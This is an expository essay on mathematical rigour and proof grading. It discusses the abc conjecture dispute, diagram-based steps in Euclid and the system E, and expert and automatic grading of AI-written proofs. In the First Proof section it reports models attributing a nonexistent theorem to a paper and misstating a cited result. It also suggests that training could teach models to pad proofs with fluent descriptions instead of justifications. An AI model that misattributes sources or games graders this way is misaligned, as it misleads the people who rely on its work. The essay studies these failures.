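The standard view of rigour, as philosophers often call it, is that an informal proof is valid if a mathematician could turn it into a formal one. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (Pelc, 2014) discusses a moderate version by the philosopher Jody Azzouni, in which an ordinary proof indicates a formal derivation that a machine could check, even if nobody writes it out. Azzouni argues that this explains why mathematicians agree so readily about proofs in ordinary language. If two readers are judging whether the same derivation exists, they should usually reach the same verdict.

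On the standard view, a proof has a correct grade even when readers overlook an error in it. The proof that uses the false rule about divisors is invalid no matter how many readers accept it, because no formal proof can contain that step. Hardy and Wright's shorter proof is valid, because anyone can supply the missing lines about odd numbers. Two readers who give it 0.5 and 1 disagree about its presentation rather than its validity.

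But the view needs a limit on how much a reader may add. Suppose a student writes only, "√2 is irrational, as is easily shown." A mathematician could turn this into a formal proof by supplying the entire argument, but nobody would give the student full marks. The proof has to contain enough for the intended reader to complete it, and the professors disagreed about how much is enough. A reader can use formal logic to check whether a step follows from earlier ones, but not whether the text has justified it adequately.

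Settling disagreements about methods also requires a further choice. The argument about √2^√2 has a formal version in ordinary logic but not in the intuitionists' logic, so its correct grade depends on which logic is used. The standard view supports those who accept the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, because on that view a proof can be valid even if no person can follow every step.

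Critics object to the link between informal and formal proofs. According to Pelc, the philosopher Yehuda Rav argues that mathematicians are convinced by what the terms in a proof mean, which a formal system cannot capture. Rav also points out that no machine can check whether a formal version is faithful to the original. If a proof checker rejected the formal version of a well-known proof, mathematicians would suspect a mistake in the translation before they doubted the theorem.

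Pelc objects instead that derivations that exist only in principle can't give anyone more confidence in a theorem, because nobody knows whether real theorems have derivations short enough to carry out. He contrasts this with an imagined world where every published theorem has a formal derivation of at most 1,000 steps, which may cite earlier theorems, and journals check these derivations by computer and store them in a shared archive. In that world, readers who trusted the axioms, the rules of logic, the program, the computer and its operator should believe the theorems.

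Computer-checked proofs have since considerably weakened this objection. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how the Lean developers checked the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about 17 million lines of code, within a day of its announcement. According to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, AI took 11 days to produce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a task for which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had planned five years. Long formal proofs are thus becoming practical, and Lean's library of earlier results resembles the archive Pelc imagined.

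Pelc is still right that a successful formal check is evidence for the theorem but not necessarily for the informal proof it started from, because whoever writes the formal version may repair a flaw along the way. This matters for grading because graders are marking the text, not the theorem.

Some critics go further and treat proof as a social matter. Davies and colleagues quote the mathematician Yuri Manin, who wrote that a proof becomes a proof after the community accepts it as one. If validity were only a matter of acceptance, a step on which qualified mathematicians permanently disagreed would have no correct grade, and the most informative label would be the share of mathematicians who accept it.

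Taken literally, the social view implies that Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem was valid for 11 years and then became invalid. It is more natural to say that the proof was wrong all along and nobody had noticed. The social view is more convincing about gaps, because the acceptable level of detail does depend on a community's habits. Whether a step follows therefore has a correct answer once the rules of logic are fixed, but deciding whether a proof is complete also requires specifying the reader.

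### Deep disagreement and the abc conjecture

Experts can disagree for years even when a question has a correct answer. Philosophers call a disagreement deep if it comes from a clash of basic principles, so both sides can be careful, consistent and unbiased and still not resolve it. Aberdein argues that the dispute over the abc conjecture is a deep disagreement in research mathematics.

The conjecture concerns positive whole numbers a and b with no common prime factor, and their sum c. Let d be the product of all the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually d is much larger than c. For 15 + 28 = 43, it is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 43 = 9,030. But for 1 + 63 = 64, it is only 2 × 3 × 7 = 42, which is smaller than c. The conjecture states that for every ε > 0, only finitely many such sums satisfy

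c > d^(1 + ε)

With ε = 0.1, the sum 1 + 63 = 64 is one of these exceptions, because 42^1.1 is about 61.

In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, about 500 pages in total, in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture using a new theory called inter-universal Teichmüller theory. The dispute centres on Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. It comes after hundreds of pages of definitions and results with short proofs, and the fourth paper derives the conjecture from it.

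In December 2017, Peter Scholze, a leading number theorist, said publicly that the proof of the corollary had a gap. He and Jakob Stix went to Kyoto in March 2018 to discuss it with Mochizuki, and left convinced that there was no proof and that small changes could not fix the argument. Mochizuki's theory keeps many copies of the same mathematical objects distinct. Scholze and Stix argued that the copies are redundant and that identifying them with one another makes the argument inconsistent.

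Mochizuki agrees that the simplified theory is absurd but denies that it is his theory. In his view, the proof depends on the relations between the copies, which the simplification destroys. The papers appeared in 2021 with the disputed proof essentially unchanged. Mochizuki was editor-in-chief of the journal, but a special committee handled the papers without him. Scholze then reviewed the papers for one of the two main reviewing services in mathematics and wrote that the argument was not a proof. The other service published a review by an ally of Mochizuki that did not mention the objection.

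To show that the disagreement is deep, Aberdein applies four conditions from the philosopher Michael Lynch:

| Condition | The abc dispute |
|---|---|
| Both sides have the same goal | They want to know whether the papers prove the conjecture |
| They rely on different principles, which can lead to incompatible beliefs | They disagree about who is expert enough to judge |
| No further principle that both accept would settle the matter | Neither peer review nor a formal proof has settled it |
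| Each side can defend its principle only by circular argument | Each appeals to expertise that the other side questions |

Mochizuki estimated that about ten mathematicians understood his theory well enough to judge it. His critics don't accept that everyone else is unqualified. Peer review could not settle the disagreement, because choosing referees means deciding who the experts are. Aberdein argued in 2022 that a formal proof could not settle it either, because anyone writing one would first have to decide whether Scholze and Stix's simplification was faithful, which is the point in dispute.

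A long, obscure proof can be under suspicion without causing such a deadlock. For example, mathematicians long assumed that Kurt Heegner's 1952 proof of a result in number theory had a serious gap that came from earlier work. One of them then re-examined the proof and found that the gap was very minor, and the proof gained acceptance.

The abc dispute can be deep and still have a correct answer. Aberdein himself describes the relation between Mochizuki's theory and the simplified one as ultimately a matter of fact. Under the standard view, the corollary either follows from the earlier results or doesn't, so one side is mistaken. But the two sides have no method that both would accept for finding out which one.

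Joshi (2025) has since taken a third position in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*. He argues that the proof needs many different versions of a certain structure and that Mochizuki has not properly established that they exist. According to Joshi, Scholze and Stix recognized this problem but wrongly concluded that such versions cannot exist. If he is right, Mochizuki's proof is incomplete and the best-known objection to it is also mistaken, so a grader who relied on that objection could correctly reject the proof for the wrong reason.

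Mochizuki is now trying to formalize the theory in Lean. In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) reports that his group has skeleton code for the last part of the argument leading to Corollary 3.12, but that it needs more detail before release. He considers the logic simple and values Lean mainly as a way to communicate it without misinterpretation. The group is early in the first of the project's five stages, which is to derive the corollary from Theorem 3.11. Completing that stage would not answer Joshi, who thinks Theorem 3.11 itself lacks a complete proof.

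A formal proof of the abc conjecture would settle whether it is true, because the conjecture's statement is short and mathematicians can check it without understanding Mochizuki's theory. Such a proof might not settle whether the 2021 papers contained a proof, since it could fill gaps that the papers left. A failed attempt to formalize the papers would settle even less, because Mochizuki's supporters could blame the translation into code.

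Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reports that most of the field still regards the conjecture as open and that few experts want to discuss the matter. Benjamin Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto, is organizing an international research year for 2027 and 2028 to bring people together on related ideas outside the disputed theory.

### Whether mathematicians agree unusually well

Many philosophers and mathematicians think that mathematicians agree about proofs far more than other scholars agree about arguments in their fields, and some of the evidence supports them. Weber and Czocher found a strong consensus on ordinary proofs. Of the famous cases in Brent where experts could examine the claimed proof, only Mochizuki's is still in dispute. Mathematicians also seem to disagree less about what a proof is than the philosophical literature suggests. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) evaluated explanations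 of what mathematicians mean by proof using comparative judgement, in which judges repeatedly choose the better of two answers. They found that mathematicians broadly agreed on which explanations were good.

However, people can agree on a definition and still apply it differently. The four professors who marked undergraduates' work agreed on what makes a good proof but gave very different marks. The consensus on ordinary proofs is also compatible with the split over the calculus argument, since mathematicians may agree on clean proofs by familiar methods and disagree when an elementary argument contains a doubtful step. Davies and colleagues regard how much mathematicians disagree, and where, as open questions.

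Much of the agreement also takes time. Mathematicians now agree that Kempe's proof is wrong and Wiles's is right, but only after critics found faults in both and Wiles repaired his. A grader's verdict is more like one early reader's opinion. Qualified judges disagreed on almost one in ten competition proofs by language models, even though they only had to pass or fail each one.

Mathematicians also agree more easily on published proofs because authors, colleagues and referees have usually filled many of the gaps and replaced many of the unconvincing arguments before most mathematicians see them. A model's proof normally reaches its graders without any such revision by people, so mathematicians would probably agree less on models' proofs than they do on published ones.

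## Steps that rest on diagrams

When Weber and Czocher required mathematicians to say whether a purely visual argument was a valid proof, 38% said it was not. Such judgments are hard to predict, partly because diagrams can play very different roles in a proof.

Sometimes a diagram only illustrates the text. Viviani's theorem states that for any point P inside an equilateral triangle, the distances from P to the three sides add up to the triangle's height. Doyle, Kutler and colleagues prove this in *Proofs Without Words and Beyond* by joining P to the corners, which cuts the triangle into three smaller ones. If s is the side, h the height and p, q and r the three distances, comparing areas gives ½sh = ½sp + ½sq + ½sr, so h = p + q + r. A figure makes this easier to follow, but the proof is complete without one.

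Some diagrams only illustrate a proof, and a grader can safely ignore them. Others supply a fact about position that is missing from the text, such as the order of three points on a line. In a "proof without words", the diagram is the whole argument. In the last two cases, the grader has to decide what a reader may infer from the figure.

### Two circles that visibly meet

The first proposition of Euclid's *Elements* constructs an equilateral triangle on a given segment AB. Euclid draws one circle with centre A that passes through B, and another with centre B that passes through A. Let C be a point where the circles meet. AC and AB are radii of the first circle, so they are equal. BC and AB are radii of the second, so they are equal too, and all three sides of triangle ABC are equal.

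Murphy, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Autoformalizing Euclidean Geometry* that Euclid never proves the circles meet. Few readers object, because the circles plainly meet in any drawing.

The step does have a gap, though. If A is at (0, 0) and B at (1, 0), the circles meet only at (½, √3/2) and (½, −√3/2). In a plane containing only the points with rational coordinates, neither meeting point exists, because √3 is irrational, so the circles cross without sharing a point. Euclid's stated postulates do not clearly rule out such a plane. The step is true in the ordinary plane, but its justification comes from the figure or from an axiom Euclid did not state.

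### A false proof that every triangle is isosceles

In a well-known fallacy, the fact that the reader takes from the figure is wrong. The argument claims to show that AB = AC in every triangle ABC:

1. Suppose AB and AC differ. Then the line that bisects the angle at A crosses the perpendicular bisector of BC at a single point, O.
2. Draw perpendiculars from O to the lines AB and AC, meeting them at E and F. The right-angled triangles AOE and AOF have equal angles at A and share the side AO, so they are congruent. Hence AE = AF and OE = OF.
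3. O lies on the perpendicular bisector of BC, so OB = OC. The right-angled triangles OEB and OFC therefore have equal hypotenuses, and OE = OF, so they are congruent too. Hence EB = FC.
4. Adding these lengths gives AB = AE + EB = AF + FC = AC, so the two sides are equal after all.

The first three steps of the argument are correct. The usual figure shows O inside the triangle, E between A and B, and F between A and C. But O always lies outside the triangle, beyond BC, and only one of E and F lies on a side. If AB = 6 and AC = 4, for example, then AE and AF are both 5, and EB and FC are both 1. E lies between A and B, so AB = 5 + 1, but F lies beyond C, so AC = 5 − 1. The lengths in the argument are all correct, and its only mistake is to add FC to AF instead of subtracting it.

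A slightly careless drawing can hide this. When AB and AC are nearly equal, the two lines that meet at O nearly coincide, so a small error in either line moves O a long way.

A grader that sees only the text has enough information to find the error, because the construction fixes where every point lies. It could notice that step 4 assumes without justification that F is between A and C, or try a triangle with sides 6 and 4 and find that the assumption is false. A grader that also sees the figure might do worse if it trusts a bad drawing.

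This example is easier than most because every grader knows that some triangles are not isosceles and will look for the mistake. When the theorem is true, the conclusion gives a grader no reason to be suspicious, and a line like AC = AF + FC looks like routine arithmetic. But a grader that demanded a justification for every fact about position would reject many good geometry proofs, including the first one in Euclid's Elements, so it needs a way to tell which of these facts a proof can take from the diagram without justification.

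### What a reader may take from a figure

Euclid takes a claim from a figure only if it would survive a slight distortion of the figure, such as the claim that a point lies between two others or that two lines cross. The philosopher Ken Manders, who noticed this pattern, calls such claims co-exact. He calls a claim exact if a slight distortion could make it false, as with the claim that two segments have the same length. Euclid always justifies exact claims in words. *A formal system for Euclid's Elements* (Avigad, Dean and Mumma, 2008) takes Manders's observation as its starting point.

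Euclid's proof about exterior angles uses both exact and co-exact claims. He extends side BC of a triangle ABC beyond C to D, and wants to show that the angle ACD is greater than the angle at A. He marks the midpoint M of AC and extends BM by its own length to N. Congruent triangles then show that the angle at A equals the angle ACN, an exact claim that Euclid argues for in words. In the figure, the line CN runs inside the angle ACD, so ACN is a part of ACD and must be smaller. Euclid takes the co-exact claim that CN lies inside the angle from the figure without comment.

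Manders's distinction does not by itself rule out the isosceles fallacy, because the claim that F lies between A and C is also co-exact. Another problem is that a figure shows only one case. Avigad and colleagues illustrate this with a line through two points A and B, and two more points C and D on opposite sides of it. The line CD crosses AB at a point E. Most people would draw a neat cross, with E between C and D and also between A and B. E must lie between C and D, because they are on opposite sides of the line AB, but it could be anywhere on that line. A quarter turn of the page swaps the two pairs of points, so the reader can't tell which fact is safe from the drawing alone and also has to know how the figure was constructed.

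Logicians have tried two ways to deal with this. In Nathaniel Miller's formal system, a proof must consider every arrangement that a construction could produce, which can lead to an unmanageable number of cases. John Mumma instead allowed a proof to use only the features of the figure that its construction guarantees. The system E of Avigad, Dean and Mumma follows the second approach but uses no drawing. Its "diagram" is the list of facts about position that follow directly from the construction.

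A proof in E consists of construction steps, which add points, lines and circles, and deduction steps, which establish facts about them. Some deductions derive facts about position from other facts about position, and some do the same for size. "Transfer" steps derive a fact of one kind from a fact of the other. For example, if one angle lies inside another, it is smaller. In Euclid's first proposition, the rules of E imply that the two circles meet because each passes through the other's centre, which is a point inside that other circle.

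E is as strict as modern geometry. Avigad and colleagues prove that E can derive a statement in its scope exactly when the statement is true of ruler-and-compass constructions. E is slightly stricter than Euclid, who usually assumes without saying so that two points are different or that three points do not lie on a line. E requires these conditions to be stated. It also requires a short extra argument in Euclid's second proposition to show that a point lies inside a circle. The mathematician Wu Wen-tsün thought that exceptional cases, such as points that coincide or lie on a line, prevented Euclid's whole method from being rigorous, but Avigad and colleagues know of no proof in the *Elements* that needs substantial changes to deal with them.

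For more than two thousand years, readers of Euclid agreed about which steps were acceptable, although nobody had written the rules down. Qualified readers can therefore agree about steps that rest on diagrams, at least in a style of proof they have all learned.

### Software that supplies the diagram steps

Murphy and colleagues built a version of E in Lean. Their collection of proofs, LeanEuclid, contains all 48 propositions of Book I of the *Elements*. The proofs follow Euclid closely and leave out the same steps about position that he does.

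When a proof introduces the point where two circles meet, Lean first looks for an earlier line establishing that they do meet. If it finds none, it calls a solver, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. The solver receives the known facts, E's rules of deduction and the claim that the circles do not meet. If these can't all be true together, the circles must meet, and the proof continues.

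The solver may not add points, lines or circles. Murphy and colleagues reason that finding a helpful construction takes creativity, while deducing facts about existing objects is mechanical. This restriction precisely defines a gap that any reader could fill. Earlier formal versions of Book I had to spell out every fact about position, and their proofs were much longer than Euclid's.

The isosceles argument would fail at step 4, because the solver can't establish that F lies between A and C when this is false. However, the software is limited as a general grader for geometry, because Avigad and colleagues modelled E on the first four books of the *Elements*, while olympiad proofs draw on many later theorems. Lean also cannot fully check the solver's results, so a user has to trust the solver as well as Lean.

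Somebody must also translate the prose into Lean. In the 2024 tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 translated 18.9% of the theorem statements correctly. GPT-4V, a version that can process images, correctly translated 21.0% of the statements and 23.1% of the proofs. Today's models are far better at writing Lean, but a translation can still fix an error about position in the original proof or introduce a new one.

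### When the picture is the whole proof

A well-known picture shows that 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. A line cuts a square of area 1 in half, and one half gets the label 1/2. Another line halves the unlabelled part, and one of the two pieces gets the label 1/4. The cutting and labelling continue in the same way. After n cuts, the labelled pieces cover everything except an area of 1/2ⁿ.

Azzouni once defended a moderate version of the standard view of rigour, but now uses this picture to argue against tying informal proofs to formal ones. He criticises the version defended by Yacin Hamami and by Jeremy Avigad, one of the designers of E. Azzouni finds the picture utterly convincing, with no gaps for a reader to fill in. A formal version would be convincing because it preserves what the picture already makes evident, so he thinks it can't be what justifies the picture.

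One reply is that the standard view does not cover such pictures. Hamami and Avigad aim to describe the arguments that working mathematicians accept as rigorous, and mathematicians disagree about whether pictures qualify. Even Roger Nelsen, who edited several collections of proofs without words, wrote in the first of them that they are not really proofs. On this reply, the picture is not a counterexample to the standard view, just as a persuasive experiment would not be.

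The same reply concedes part of Azzouni's case. In a modern textbook, the theorem is about a limit, meaning that the sums 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, … come as close to 1 as anyone could ask and stay that close. The picture shows pieces filling a square, which proves the textbook theorem only if the modern definition of an infinite sum matches this intuitive idea. History suggests that it does. In 1760, Leonhard Euler used 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 as a clear example of a series with a sum, and Augustin-Louis Cauchy's 1821 definition fits the picture well. If mathematicians designed the definition to capture the idea in the picture, then the picture can justify the theorem without a formal proof, and the standard view does not describe every way of justifying a theorem.

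The first part of the reply protects the standard view, but if the view applies only to arguments that mathematicians already accept as rigorous, it can't help a grader judge an argument whose rigour is in dispute. For this picture, at least, a writer can easily avoid the dispute by adding that the uncovered area after n cuts is 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0. Hardly any grader would reject the resulting proof.

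Other pictures are harder to complete because it is unclear which argument they stand for. Doyle and colleagues surveyed more than 80 published proofs without words and found that few determine a particular chain of reasoning. One picture of Viviani's theorem seems to represent a proof that makes little use of areas. A picture of the law of cosines depends on an unstated equation. Another illustrates the rule that the sum of the cubes of the whole numbers from 1 to n equals the square of their sum, but it shows only the case n = 3, where 1 + 8 + 27 = 36 = (1 + 2 + 3)².

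Doyle and colleagues describe two typical reactions to such pictures. Some mathematicians insist that a proof must make its premises and inferences explicit, while others accept whatever would fully convince an astute reader. The first group would mark down most of these pictures, however convincing they are. A grader from the second group has to work out the argument before judging it, so the grade partly reflects the grader's own reasoning.

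### How readers judge pictures and captions

University students make a distinction similar to the one between a safe feature of a figure and an accident of the drawing. Zhen, Mejia-Ramos and Weber, in *Mathematics majors' perceptions of the admissibility of graphical inferences in proofs*, first watched 12 mathematics students and recent graduates write proofs. One task was to show that the only real solution of x³ + 5x = 3x² + sin x is x = 0. Several participants moved everything to one side, called the result f(x), and looked at a graph. Zhen and colleagues call it a perceptual inference to see from the graph that the slope of f is always positive, because this relies on how the particular curve looks. They call the next step, arguing that a rising curve can't cross the axis twice, a deductive inference, because it relies on what must be true of any such curve.

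In a second study, 90 mathematics students judged three proofs, each containing one inference of each kind. The researchers told 40 of the students to treat the proofs as answers in a real analysis exam, and the other 50 to treat them as answers in a first-year calculus exam:

| Exam setting | Kind of inference | Accepted it in a proof | Expected a professor to deduct points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real analysis | Perceptual | 22% | 78% |
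| Real analysis | Deductive | 69% | 40% |
| First-year calculus | Perceptual | 31% | 60% |
| First-year calculus | Deductive | 73% | 25% |

The students' own standards did not differ reliably between the two courses, but the students expected professors to be stricter in real analysis. The study did not collect data from professors, so it does not show how they would have marked these proofs.

Asking for a justification in words can expose an error hidden by a figure. In the first study, one participant had to prove that a curve that always bends upwards stays below the straight line joining two of its points. She supposed that some point of the curve lay above the line, and drew it higher than both ends of the line. From the drawing she concluded that the curve rose and then fell. When she tried to write this as an inequality, she said, "I've drawn a picture in a way that tricks me," because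 she realized that the line might slope steeply, so the point could be above the line but lower than one of its ends.

In the equation problem, by contrast, the perceptual inference was correct and could be justified with one line of algebra. The slope of f is 3x² − 6x + 5 − cos x, which equals 3(x − 1)² + 2 − cos x, so it is never less than 1. One participant looked for such a justification, did not find one in the time allowed, and stated without proof that the slope was positive. If a grader deducted points for this, the deduction would be for the missing justification, since the step itself is true.

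A caption can make a picture more persuasive even if it adds no argument. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos, in *On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics*, showed mathematicians and students two images supporting Young's inequality, which compares the area of a rectangle with the areas beside and below a rising curve. Half the participants saw only the images. The others also saw a paragraph that described them. The table shows how many thought that the evidence made the claim "definitely true":

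| Participants | Images only | Images with description |
|---|---|---|
| Research mathematicians | 9 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Undergraduates | 2 of 24 | 13 of 34 |

Inglis and Mejía-Ramos ran a second experiment to test whether the description had merely helped people find the relevant parts of the images. This time, the images without a description had arrows pointing to those parts. The described version was still more persuasive. The researchers suggest that mathematicians worry less about relying on a picture when they read the same information in words. The description may also have helped by stating which area each side of the inequality stood for, which the arrows could not do.

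In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, mathematicians rated a visual argument almost 20 percentage points more persuasive when they knew that the famous mathematician J. E. Littlewood had written it. A model's proof has no famous author, but the model can easily add a fluent description of a figure. If automatic graders react to descriptions as people do, training could teach the model to describe configurations at length instead of justifying its claims about them.

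### How grading and training deal with configurations

The simplest policy is to avoid figures. Qu and colleagues removed every problem involving an image from QED-Nano's training data because their model works only with text, but they kept geometry problems that describe the configuration in words. This removes the difficulty of reading a figure, but a proof can still assume that a point lies on the wrong side of a line.

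Olympiad markers may deduct points from a proof that covers only one of several possible configurations. The size of the deduction usually depends on whether the same argument works in the missing cases with small changes. Two markers can easily disagree about this, especially if the proof merely says that the other cases are similar.

Writers can avoid many of these cases by using directed angles. Suppose four points A, B, C and D lie on a circle. If C and D are on the same side of the line AB, the angles ACB and ADB are equal. If they are on opposite sides, the angles add up to 180°, so an ordinary proof has to treat the two cases separately. A directed angle is the anticlockwise turn that takes one line to another, ignoring multiples of 180°. If the angle at C is a turn of 70° and D is on the other side of AB, the angle at D is a turn of 110° in the opposite direction, or −110°. Adding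 180° gives 70°, so the directed angles are equal in both cases.

Directed lengths would similarly repair step 4 of the isosceles argument. AC = AF + FC would then always be true, but in the example FC is −1 and EB is +1. The congruent triangles show only that FC and EB have the same size. Directed angles are less useful in proofs that bisect angles, because halving an angle known only up to multiples of 180° leaves two possible answers, 90° apart.

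Coordinates also avoid the need for a figure, because the sign of a number shows which side of a line a point is on. But the calculations are often long, which makes them hard to check.

Language models make the kind of mistake that these methods prevent. In *Reliable Proof Generation with LLMs via Analogical Retrieval and Symbolic Verification* (Sultan, Stern and Shahaf, 2025), models solved school geometry problems from written and formal descriptions without seeing the figures. In one typical error, involving three arcs of a circle, a model wrote BOD + BOA = AOD when the correct relation was BOD = BOA + AOD. As in the isosceles argument, the model had the right quantities but the wrong order. Such errors were less common for points on a line, where the formal description listed the order explicitly.

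Sultan and colleagues had models write proofs as sequences of named theorems and used a program to check every step. OpenAI's o1 found the correct numerical answer to 45 of 50 problems but gave a valid proof for only 26, even with several attempts and the program's feedback. When the models were also given proofs of similar problems, o1 proved 40 and GPT-5 proved 48. The program could check positions because it had a complete formal description of each problem, which a grader of ordinary prose lacks.

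### How well graders handle such steps

No published test appears to measure how accurately automatic graders judge steps in prose proofs that rest on a diagram. Ma and colleagues report that geometry accounted for about a quarter of ProofGrader's failures, more than most subjects. But algebra accounted for just as many, and algebra problems seldom involve figures, so this does not show that diagrams caused the geometry failures.

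The nearest evidence comes from *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (Yue and Qu, 2026). A small, 7-billion-parameter model solved geometry problems from text descriptions, and GPT-5.4 judged whether its reasoning followed from the given facts. Yue and Qu selected one solution with a correct numerical answer for each of 195 problems. GPT-5.4, which was not told that the answers were correct, judged the reasoning sound in 12 solutions and faulty in 181, and was uncertain about two. Common faults were inventing relations and applying theorems whose conditions did not hold.

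About 12% of GPT-5.4's rejections, including rejections of solutions with wrong answers, involved facts about the configuration that the text did not fully settle. Yue and Qu regard this as a possible source of wrong rejections. In some of these cases, the original figure may have shown the fact that GPT-5.4 considered unsupported. A human reviewer agreed with GPT-5.4 on all 20 verdicts examined, but only eight of those were rejections. Even if every rejection based on the configuration were wrong, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that a random sample of eight rejections included none of them.

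A grader that could draw an accurate figure would have another way to check such facts. Some systems already combine reasoning with drawing. *How RL Unlocks the Aha Moment in Geometric Interleaved Reasoning* (2026) prompts a model that can process images to judge whether a figure faithfully shows what the current step claims to construct. This check does not establish that the step is valid. *SketchJudge* (2026) tests whether models can mark students' hand-drawn diagrams, with or without a correct diagram for comparison, but these diagrams are answers to problems rather than parts of proofs.

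Models are still unreliable at drawing. *Solving Is Not Drawing* (Peng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collected 954 geometry problems from American and international competitions, each with a human-written figure in Asymptote, a programming language for diagrams. Five models wrote their own Asymptote programs. On average, only 36.14% of the programs ran without error, and individual models ranged from about 21% to 59%. Another model scored the resulting figures against the human ones, and none of the five averaged above 53.2 out of 100. Giving the models the full solution made their programs look more like the human ones but did not improve the figures.

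These results are weaker evidence about geometric understanding than the title suggests. A program that fails to run may contain only a coding mistake, and Peng and colleagues allowed one attempt per problem. Several of the models were small, fast versions, and so was the model that compared the figures. A correct figure could also lose marks for differing from the human one. Peng and colleagues compared the drawings with published scores on a different set of questions, rather than having the models solve the same problems.

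*MathVis* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on 512 drawing tasks from 27 areas of mathematics, many of them at university level. A figure passed only if it met every mathematical requirement and was clear to read. GPT-6 Astra passed 31.25% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5 26.56% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 22.85%. About 94% of GPT-6 Astra's outputs met the technical requirements, so coding mistakes do not explain its low score. Typical faults in the published examples include reversed arrows and intersections in the wrong place. The models worked without tools, and Wei and colleagues did not test whether access to a good figure improves a model's reasoning.

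For many geometry proofs, a grader that can run programs can check claims about position more simply than by drawing. It can choose a few triangles at random, calculate where every point lies and test each claim. One triangle with sides of 6 and 4 is enough to refute the isosceles argument. A claim that holds in every trial is still unproved, but the grader has good reason to treat the omission as a gap in the writing rather than an error.

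## Proofs of new results: referees and proof assistants

Unlike an olympiad problem, a new result usually has no checked solution to compare a proof with, so a grader can't assume that the claim is true. The proof may also rest on papers that only a few specialists know. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres. The proof ran to hundreds of pages and needed extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the referees could not certify it as a whole, and Hales began looking for a way to have a computer check it.

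Language models have made it harder to decide which proofs deserve such an effort. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Terence Tao said that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible writers too, and would emphasize the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal."

### First Proof

The most detailed public record of experts grading such proofs comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems that they have solved but not published. In February 2026, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) released ten questions and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Anyone could try the questions, and nobody formally graded the attempts.

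The second round, *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), was stricter. It collected ten new problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages that another expert had checked. Several public models had already failed to solve them. The organizers then ran four AI systems themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help.

The contributors of each problem suggested referees, and the organizers recruited three per problem, 30 in all. This was the two-day meeting at Harvard mentioned in the opening section. Every submission carried a random animal name instead of its system's name and went to two or three referees. They could ask each other mathematical questions but had to reach their own verdicts. The editors then read the reports and issued a single decision, with these results for the 39 submissions:

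| Decision | Meaning | Submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only stylistic objections | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that takes significant work to repair | 3 |
| Reject | A strategy that is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

The first two decisions counted as a pass. Some referees were unsure where minor revisions ended, so the editors asked them to consider, for any error or gap, whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without having to review the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be rated lower than minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

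| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one prompt per problem | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil, from the team behind IMProofBench, submitted nothing for Problem 6. According to *ProofCouncil* (2026), repeated timeouts at OpenAI's interface stopped the run. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved that problem on its own, so ProofCouncil might well have reached seven. Technical faults also corrupted part of Momus's run.

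### Where the referees had to use judgment

One submission for Problem 8 split the referees between rejection and major revisions. Its argument depended on a statement about matroids (structures that generalize linear independence), which it presented as a known fact. Of the two sources cited for the statement, one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees spent a long time on the statement and concluded that it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They disagreed only about whether a proof with this gap was salvageable, and the editors rejected the submission.

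Problem 3 raised a different difficulty, because its full answer is unknown. It takes non-negative weights that add up to 1, switches each on independently with probability p, and asks for which p the weights that are on add up to at least p with probability at least p. This fails for p = 0.4, for example, because with three equal weights at least two have to be on, which happens with probability 0.352. The contributors had proved the inequality for all p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting it to a well-known conjecture, and suspect that it holds up to 1/3. ProofCouncil missed that connection but proved the inequality for p = 1/k with any positive whole number k, and for p = 2/k with k at least 6. All three referees recommended minor revisions and considered the mathematics novel. ProofCouncil's proof would probably have received few points under a marking scheme built from the contributors' proof.

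The referees also found that the systems tended to explain routine steps in great detail and gloss over the hardest ones. On Problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement to be proved and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's contributor, which contains no such theorem. On Problem 5, it cited a real result but claimed that a property held everywhere, when the result establishes it only almost everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues consider this error subtle for a non-expert. A grader who checks only whether the conclusion follows from the results as quoted would pass both proofs.

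First Proof's referees still had an advantage over referees of new results, because somebody had already solved every problem. Momus tried to prove the wrong answer to Problems 1 and 8, and the referees rejected the attempt at Problem 8 right away, partly because the answer was wrong. If both questions had been open, the referees would have had to find the faulty step in each proof.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned the referee reports into a test for automatic graders. It removed one system's error-filled proofs and, from the other systems, kept only the proofs on which the referees agreed. This left 16 proofs, three of them correct, and a list of 24 distinct errors in the other 13. The test can measure whether a grader finds faults that experts agree on, but three correct proofs are far too few to estimate how often the grader rejects valid proofs.

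### The third round

In October 2026, First Proof tested five systems on ten more problems, whose known proofs were at most 12 pages long. Referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026), so bad citations could lower a proof's attribution mark without affecting its correctness mark.

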